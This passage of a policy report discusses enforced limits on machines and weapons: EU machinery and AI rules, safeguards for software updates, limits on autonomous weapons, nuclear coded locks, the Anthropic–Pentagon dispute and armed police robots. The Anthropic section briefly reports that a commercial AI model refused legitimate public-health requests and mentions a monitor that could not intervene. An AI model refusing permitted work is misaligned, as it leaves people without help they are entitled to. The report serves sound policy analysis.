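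The narrow reading fits the words better, since a frozen model does not evolve, but the broad one better serves the purpose because nobody can inspect a frozen model's rules either. A new law should avoid the term. It could instead require outside assessment whenever a safety function depends on a trained model. It could add further conditions if the model keeps learning, because test results for a changing model soon go out of date.

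### What the AI omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI omnibus, which took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the member governments can block.

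The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. It must carry over duties including risk management, data governance, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

VDMA, which represents German machine makers, had campaigned for the move as a way to cut bureaucracy. It also warned that a halfway solution could create more confusion than it removed. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the practical benefit is that a maker should not need separate assessments for an AI component under the AI Act and for the complete machine.

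Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European trade unions, reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They object that nobody yet knows how completely the safeguards will carry over, and that standards cannot create a protection the law does not contain. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, blames lobbying for the change. The change was contentious. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, says it came at short notice. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that 174 members abstained in the final vote.

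The gap until 2028 is smaller than the unions suggest. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the delegated act is late or weak. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements apply from January. But the delegated act could realistically be late, given how long the guide's drafters have disagreed about AI.

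The unions' concern about definitions seems less pressing. The omnibus excludes AI used solely for convenience or performance, but it still covers any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the forklift's emergency brake should remain covered. VDMA had proposed also excluding components that a product needs to function. That could have exempted a robot in which one model both steers and avoids people, arguably the design that most needs checking. The final definition does not include VDMA's wording.

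### Software updates and tampering

An update can remove a limit that passed every earlier check. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that received six rounds of new skills. When each new version simply replaced the old one, the share of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With staged checks, there were no unsafe activations, and the robot's success rate fell only from 72.9% to 67.4%.

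The staged process first checks whether a new version still works with the robot's existing commands, safety rules and recovery procedures. The version then runs in an isolated simulation, and then in "shadow", where it processes real situations without controlling the robot. It takes control only after these stages, under monitoring and with the old version ready to be restored. Shadow running revealed 40% of the faults in new versions that the isolated tests had missed.

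These results support staged updates but do not justify trusting them completely. Fifteen runs of six rounds give at most 90 upgrades, so even if no unsafe activations were observed, the true rate could be about 3%. When behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version worked only 79.8% of the time, so a robot should stop safely if the return fails.

Under European law, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new assessment, as Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* explains. But the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create or increase a risk requiring certain new protective measures. A planned monthly update to a learned controller could fall outside it, however much the robot's behaviour changes. A clearer rule would require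 a new check whenever an update could affect a required limit, even if the manufacturer planned the update.

To show that a machine runs the approved software, a maker can calculate the software's fingerprint, a short code that in practice changes with any alteration. The maker signs the fingerprint with a secret key. At each start, a protected chip recalculates the fingerprint and blocks the software if the result does not match the signed one. Settings and maps need to be signed and checked too, because someone can defeat a speed limit by editing one number. A fingerprint does not reveal tape over a sensor or a magnet holding a guard switch closed, so inspectors still have to test the machine itself.

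The Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes. This evidence is useful only if someone who tampers with the machine cannot erase it, so copies should regularly be stored elsewhere.

In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), several industry associations representing makers complained that nobody had told them what authorities expected the logs to contain. They asked for the tampering rules to start on 11 December 2027, together with the EU's general law on the security of digital products, and for the outside assessment of AI to wait until at least two years after the guide settled its meaning. They later dropped the AI request. According to CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, the unions answered that notified bodies can be accredited without finished standards and that waiting for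 the guide could mean waiting indefinitely.

In April the Commission said it did not expect a delay. The industry's complaint about the logs is fair, and the guide's chapter on tampering came out less than three months before the rules apply. But even without a finished standard, makers can start recording which software their machines run.

### Recalls and who pays for checking

Software makes recalls faster. Cruise could correct its cars with an update instead of sending them to a mechanic, as a faulty brake would require. DJI also used an update to remove its flight limits, so the law should treat any update that loosens a required limit as a new product needing approval. Machines that rarely go online may miss an urgent correction. A rule could make them slow down or stop working after a set period without contact, provided that losing contact is not itself dangerous. The rule should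 also specify who issues corrections if the maker goes bankrupt.

The maker usually pays for checks done before sale. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports an industry estimate that the tampering rules cost more than €1 million for each basic machine design. A cost of €1 million adds €50 to each machine if the maker sells 20,000, but €5,000 if it sells 200. Small makers could reduce the cost by buying a safety controller that has already been assessed.

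Makers also choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives those bodies a reason to be lenient. A notified body approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies for medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, though they had to act on signs of a problem.

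Public authorities do most of the checking after machines are sold, and the Commission admits that they have too few resources. Inconsistent national data have also hampered its study of machinery accidents. A levy of €10 a machine on sales of 200,000 robots a year would raise €2 million for inspectors to buy robots anonymously and test them in ordinary workplaces. Testing there matters because a machine can be built to behave differently during official tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted, and researchers exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

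## Limits on weapons and armed police robots

A weapon is supposed to injure people or destroy things, so a limit on it has to separate permitted force from forbidden force. A guard on an industrial press doesn't need that distinction, because it should protect everyone's hands. If a limit on a weapon wrongly stops it from firing, an incoming missile may get through.

Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may aim only at military targets and may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, a test called proportionality.

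Most governments use the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the main problem is how the attack is triggered. The weapon reacts to its surroundings, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

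### What a weapon can measure

Some limits need only a clock, a counter or a position.

| Limit | What the weapon measures | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its own position | Whether civilians have entered the area |
| Duration | Time since activation | Whether the situation has changed |
| Target type | Shape, heat, speed or radio signals | Who is inside the vehicle, and whether they have given up |
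| Number of engagements | Attacks made so far | Whether each attack was justified |

An area limit works like a drone's geofence. Boulanin and colleagues suggest adding a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. They also recommend a fail-safe that stops the weapon, destroys it or sends it back if it leaves its area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions.

A time limit helps because the user's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter an empty area once every four hours on average. The chance that someone enters while a weapon is active is about 4% if it is active for ten minutes, and 39% if it is active for two hours.

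How well a limit on target type protects civilians depends on what else is nearby. Suppose a weapon recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for tanks. In an area with ten tanks and 200 trucks, it would attack nine tanks and four trucks, so nearly a third of its targets would be civilian. If the user first makes sure only 20 trucks remain, the share falls to about 4%. With all 200 trucks present, a cap of three engagements would reduce the expected number of trucks hit from four to about one, although it would not make any single attack more accurate.

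Arms treaties already contain limits of this kind. A 1907 convention forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Rules agreed in 1996 for scattered anti-personnel mines allow at most one in ten to fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and require a backup that leaves no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. An inspector can test compliance by laying a batch of mines and checking them after 30 and 120 days.

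### Surrender and proportionality

Attacking a soldier becomes illegal the moment they drop their rifle and raise both hands. A developer could train a detector to recognise the gesture, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to make it, and one behind a wall may make it out of view. Boulanin and colleagues point out that legal protection can be gained or lost this quickly, since a civilian who joins the fighting loses it. They conclude that technical target profiles alone cannot prevent unlawful attacks.

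Proportionality is even harder to apply. It requires comparing the likely civilian deaths with the military value of the target. The weapon's sensors cannot measure that value, because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge, for example, may matter a great deal an hour before an enemy column reaches it and very little the next day.

Boulanin and colleagues think a human will probably have to supervise or directly control every attack by weapons aimed at people. For weapons aimed at objects, such as incoming missiles, they accept that supervision might be unnecessary in a few settings where other controls keep civilians safe.

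### How well people supervise weapons

Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. After American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, their commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also tend to watch a machine less closely the more reliable they think it is.

Operators can also distrust a machine when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with an automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as a case in which operators gave too little weight to the system's output.

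Requiring an officer to approve each target does not guarantee that the officer makes a considered decision. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour, one officer has 36 seconds to examine and decide on each. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon is in effect autonomous if its operator approves its choices without scrutiny.

Proper supervision may also need more staff than buyers expect. The study quotes a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

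people needed = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1 safety officer

Ten drones with one weapon each would need 21 people. That number comes from a formula based on research on older systems and may overstate how many people newer ones need, but a rule that requires supervision should still specify how many machines one person may supervise.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known enforced limit on a weapon, the permissive action link, requires no judgement from the machine. It is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

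In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found US nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. This led to the locks, which President Kennedy ordered for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. A thief, an ally acting alone or a rogue officer who had a bomb would then be unable to set it off.

The lock would still open for a president who ordered an attack because of a false radar warning. Preventing a detonation in a fire or crash requires separate devices, for which the United States set targets in 1968: a chance of accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident.

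Many officers resisted the locks. They feared that the lock would jam, or that the code would not arrive if war had destroyed the radio stations, and some took the locks as a sign that their superiors did not trust them. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles for decades because submerged submarines are hard to reach. It relied instead on procedures that needed several crew members. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code could never delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

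Nuclear planners call this the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always fire on a valid order and never without one. Measures that help with one requirement often hurt the other. Suppose the code can reach a unit by two radio routes, each of which independently fails 5% of the time in war. If either route is enough, the weapon stays locked only 0.25% of the time, but a spy has two places to steal the code. If each route carries half the code, stealing it is harder, but the weapon stays locked almost 10% of the time.

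The lock is useful for autonomous weapons because it checks only whether an authorised person has entered a code. A drone could require a code that covers one area and expires after 20 minutes. This would stop a captured or forgotten drone from attacking, but it would not protect civilians inside the area during those 20 minutes.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them.

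The directive also sets measurable limits on attacks. A weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get its operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks and do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

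This policy is about to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It speeds up the adoption of AI and revokes some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It also orders an update of the directive on autonomous weapons (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). No new version of the directive seems to have appeared by early December.

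Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which weapons get the senior review, and it could exclude a drone that only proposes targets to an overworked officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting deadlines for the new command. The update may therefore come while the forces that will use these weapons are still taking shape.

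### Human judgement, a ban, or neither

Those who prefer human judgement to fixed limits say that the right amount of control varies too much for one rule. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while an officer planning a strike on a building may have days. A fixed limit can also stop an attack that would have spared civilians, for example if a time limit expires just before a street empties.

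This is a good argument against applying one number to all weapons. But nobody can test whether judgement was "appropriate" the way they can test whether a weapon switched itself off after 20 minutes. Judgement and fixed limits also work better together, because a commander can judge the use of a weapon in one valley for 20 minutes far more reliably than across a whole province for a week.

Supporters of a treaty ban argue that some limits depend on things no machine can measure. If a weapon cannot recognise surrender, for example, they say it should not select people as targets at all. They also argue that nobody may be clearly responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person, and that cheap autonomous weapons would let a small group kill on a large scale. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users cannot predict, and restricting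 the others by target, area, duration, scale and human supervision.

The main weakness of a ban on autonomous weapons is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which the owner can change quickly. A ban could still discourage makers from selling such weapons openly and make their use easier to condemn. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

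Opponents of both approaches say that limits put a force at a disadvantage. If a drone needs human approval for each attack, an enemy can disable it by jamming its radio link. An enemy that learns the limits can also exploit them, perhaps by driving tanks out of the permitted area or waiting for the time limit to expire.

Jamming is a strong argument against requiring approval at the moment of attack, but a much weaker one against limits on area, duration and number of engagements, which work without a radio link. Commanders also have reason to want these limits, since a weapon that wanders or stays active too long may attack their own troops. A side that accepted the limits alone would still be at some disadvantage, which is the main reason to negotiate them with others.

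### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers and long-lived scattered mines. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026.

Most of the states present wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, puts the number at more than 100. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish the negotiations within a year.

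The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. The conference instead told a group of government experts to develop an instrument "by consensus". The drafting will continue until 2028, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

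*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome more mildly than accounts that call it a collapse, and its description seems closer to the truth. The experts had previously worked on possible elements of an instrument, and they now have to write one. The conference left open whether the text will be binding, and the experts are to make a recommendation on that. They also have to agree on which weapons it covers and whether it bans any of them, and a single government can still block the result.

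Even a non-binding text could be useful if it named the quantities a weapon must limit, because armies could then write the same limits into their purchase contracts without waiting for a treaty.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest US dispute over autonomous weapons in 2026 was about Anthropic's contract with the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and had supplied them to US defence agencies since 2024. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

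No machine enforced these terms, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its models. The government version of Claude included a monitor that gave each request a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

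In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws and ordered agencies to stop using its products.

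The courts have since disagreed.

- **On 27 August** the California court set aside one designation. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company had no access to its models once they were running in national security systems.
- **On 25 September** an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves through training, and that this law covers such a risk whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for saboteurs, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

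On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The government's best argument is that enforced limits could interrupt a legitimate operation by mistake. The appeals court majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Unwanted refusals have happened on a small scale. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency CDC, which should have been using a version suited to its work. Anthropic and its partners then corrected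 the problem.

That concern is a reason to test a model for refusals before relying on it. It is a weaker reason to remove a contract term, because the term could not shut anything down. NSPM-11 now addresses the concern more directly by requiring suppliers to get government approval before disabling or changing a model that soldiers depend on. Safety corrections would presumably need approval too, so the government should be able to approve them quickly.

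The dispute also showed that a single supplier's terms can achieve little. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. For a limit on autonomous weapons to last, it has to be set in law or built into the weapon.

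A contract could also restrict where a model runs. If the model may run only in a data centre, a drone cannot keep using it to choose targets after losing its radio link. A supplier can check this restriction more easily than a ban on certain uses, because it knows where it has installed its software. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone whose link works, so the restriction would only partly limit autonomy.

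### Armed police robots and drones

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead and was hiding in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosives. Because people made every decision, a limit on autonomy would not have applied to the robot.

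On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill if lives were in imminent danger, no other option would do, and one of a few senior officers approved. After protests, the board reversed the decision a week later.

US law is stricter about armed drones than about armed robots on the ground. Since 2018 it has banned flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the FAA's authorisation, with a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The ban does not cover ground robots, and drones have no built-in mechanism to enforce it. Some states also restrict police drones. Virginia bars its police from using armed drones, while North Dakota forbids lethal weapons on police drones but allows less-lethal ones such as Tasers.

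In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) warns that people are discovering that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This claim is too broad for drones, given the federal ban, but nearly accurate for ground robots in most of the country.

Some robot makers have tried to set limits themselves. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robot had appeared at a trade show a year earlier with a rifle on its back, did not sign. The pledge has no penalties, and a buyer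 can still add a weapon to a robot even if its maker keeps the pledge.

Boston Dynamics has also supported a Massachusetts bill, first filed in 2023, that would ban weapons on robots with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal. The bomb-disposal exception needs careful wording because police robots already carry devices that fire water or shotgun rounds at suspicious packages, and an officer could point the same device at a person. A bill should prohibit using the robot against people as well as fitting it with a weapon. It should also cover improvised weapons, like the one used in Dallas, and specify whether Tasers and tear gas count as weapons.

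The military arguments against limits are weaker for police robots. Police rarely face jamming or an enemy with faster weapons, and a robot under fire has no life to defend, which removes the usual justification for shooting back. In Dallas, the robot spared officers from approaching a man who had already killed five of their colleagues. This is a serious argument for allowing remote force in an extreme case, with a senior officer's approval and a public report afterwards. But Dallas does not justify letting a police robot choose its own target, because the officers there had time to negotiate, plan and decide.
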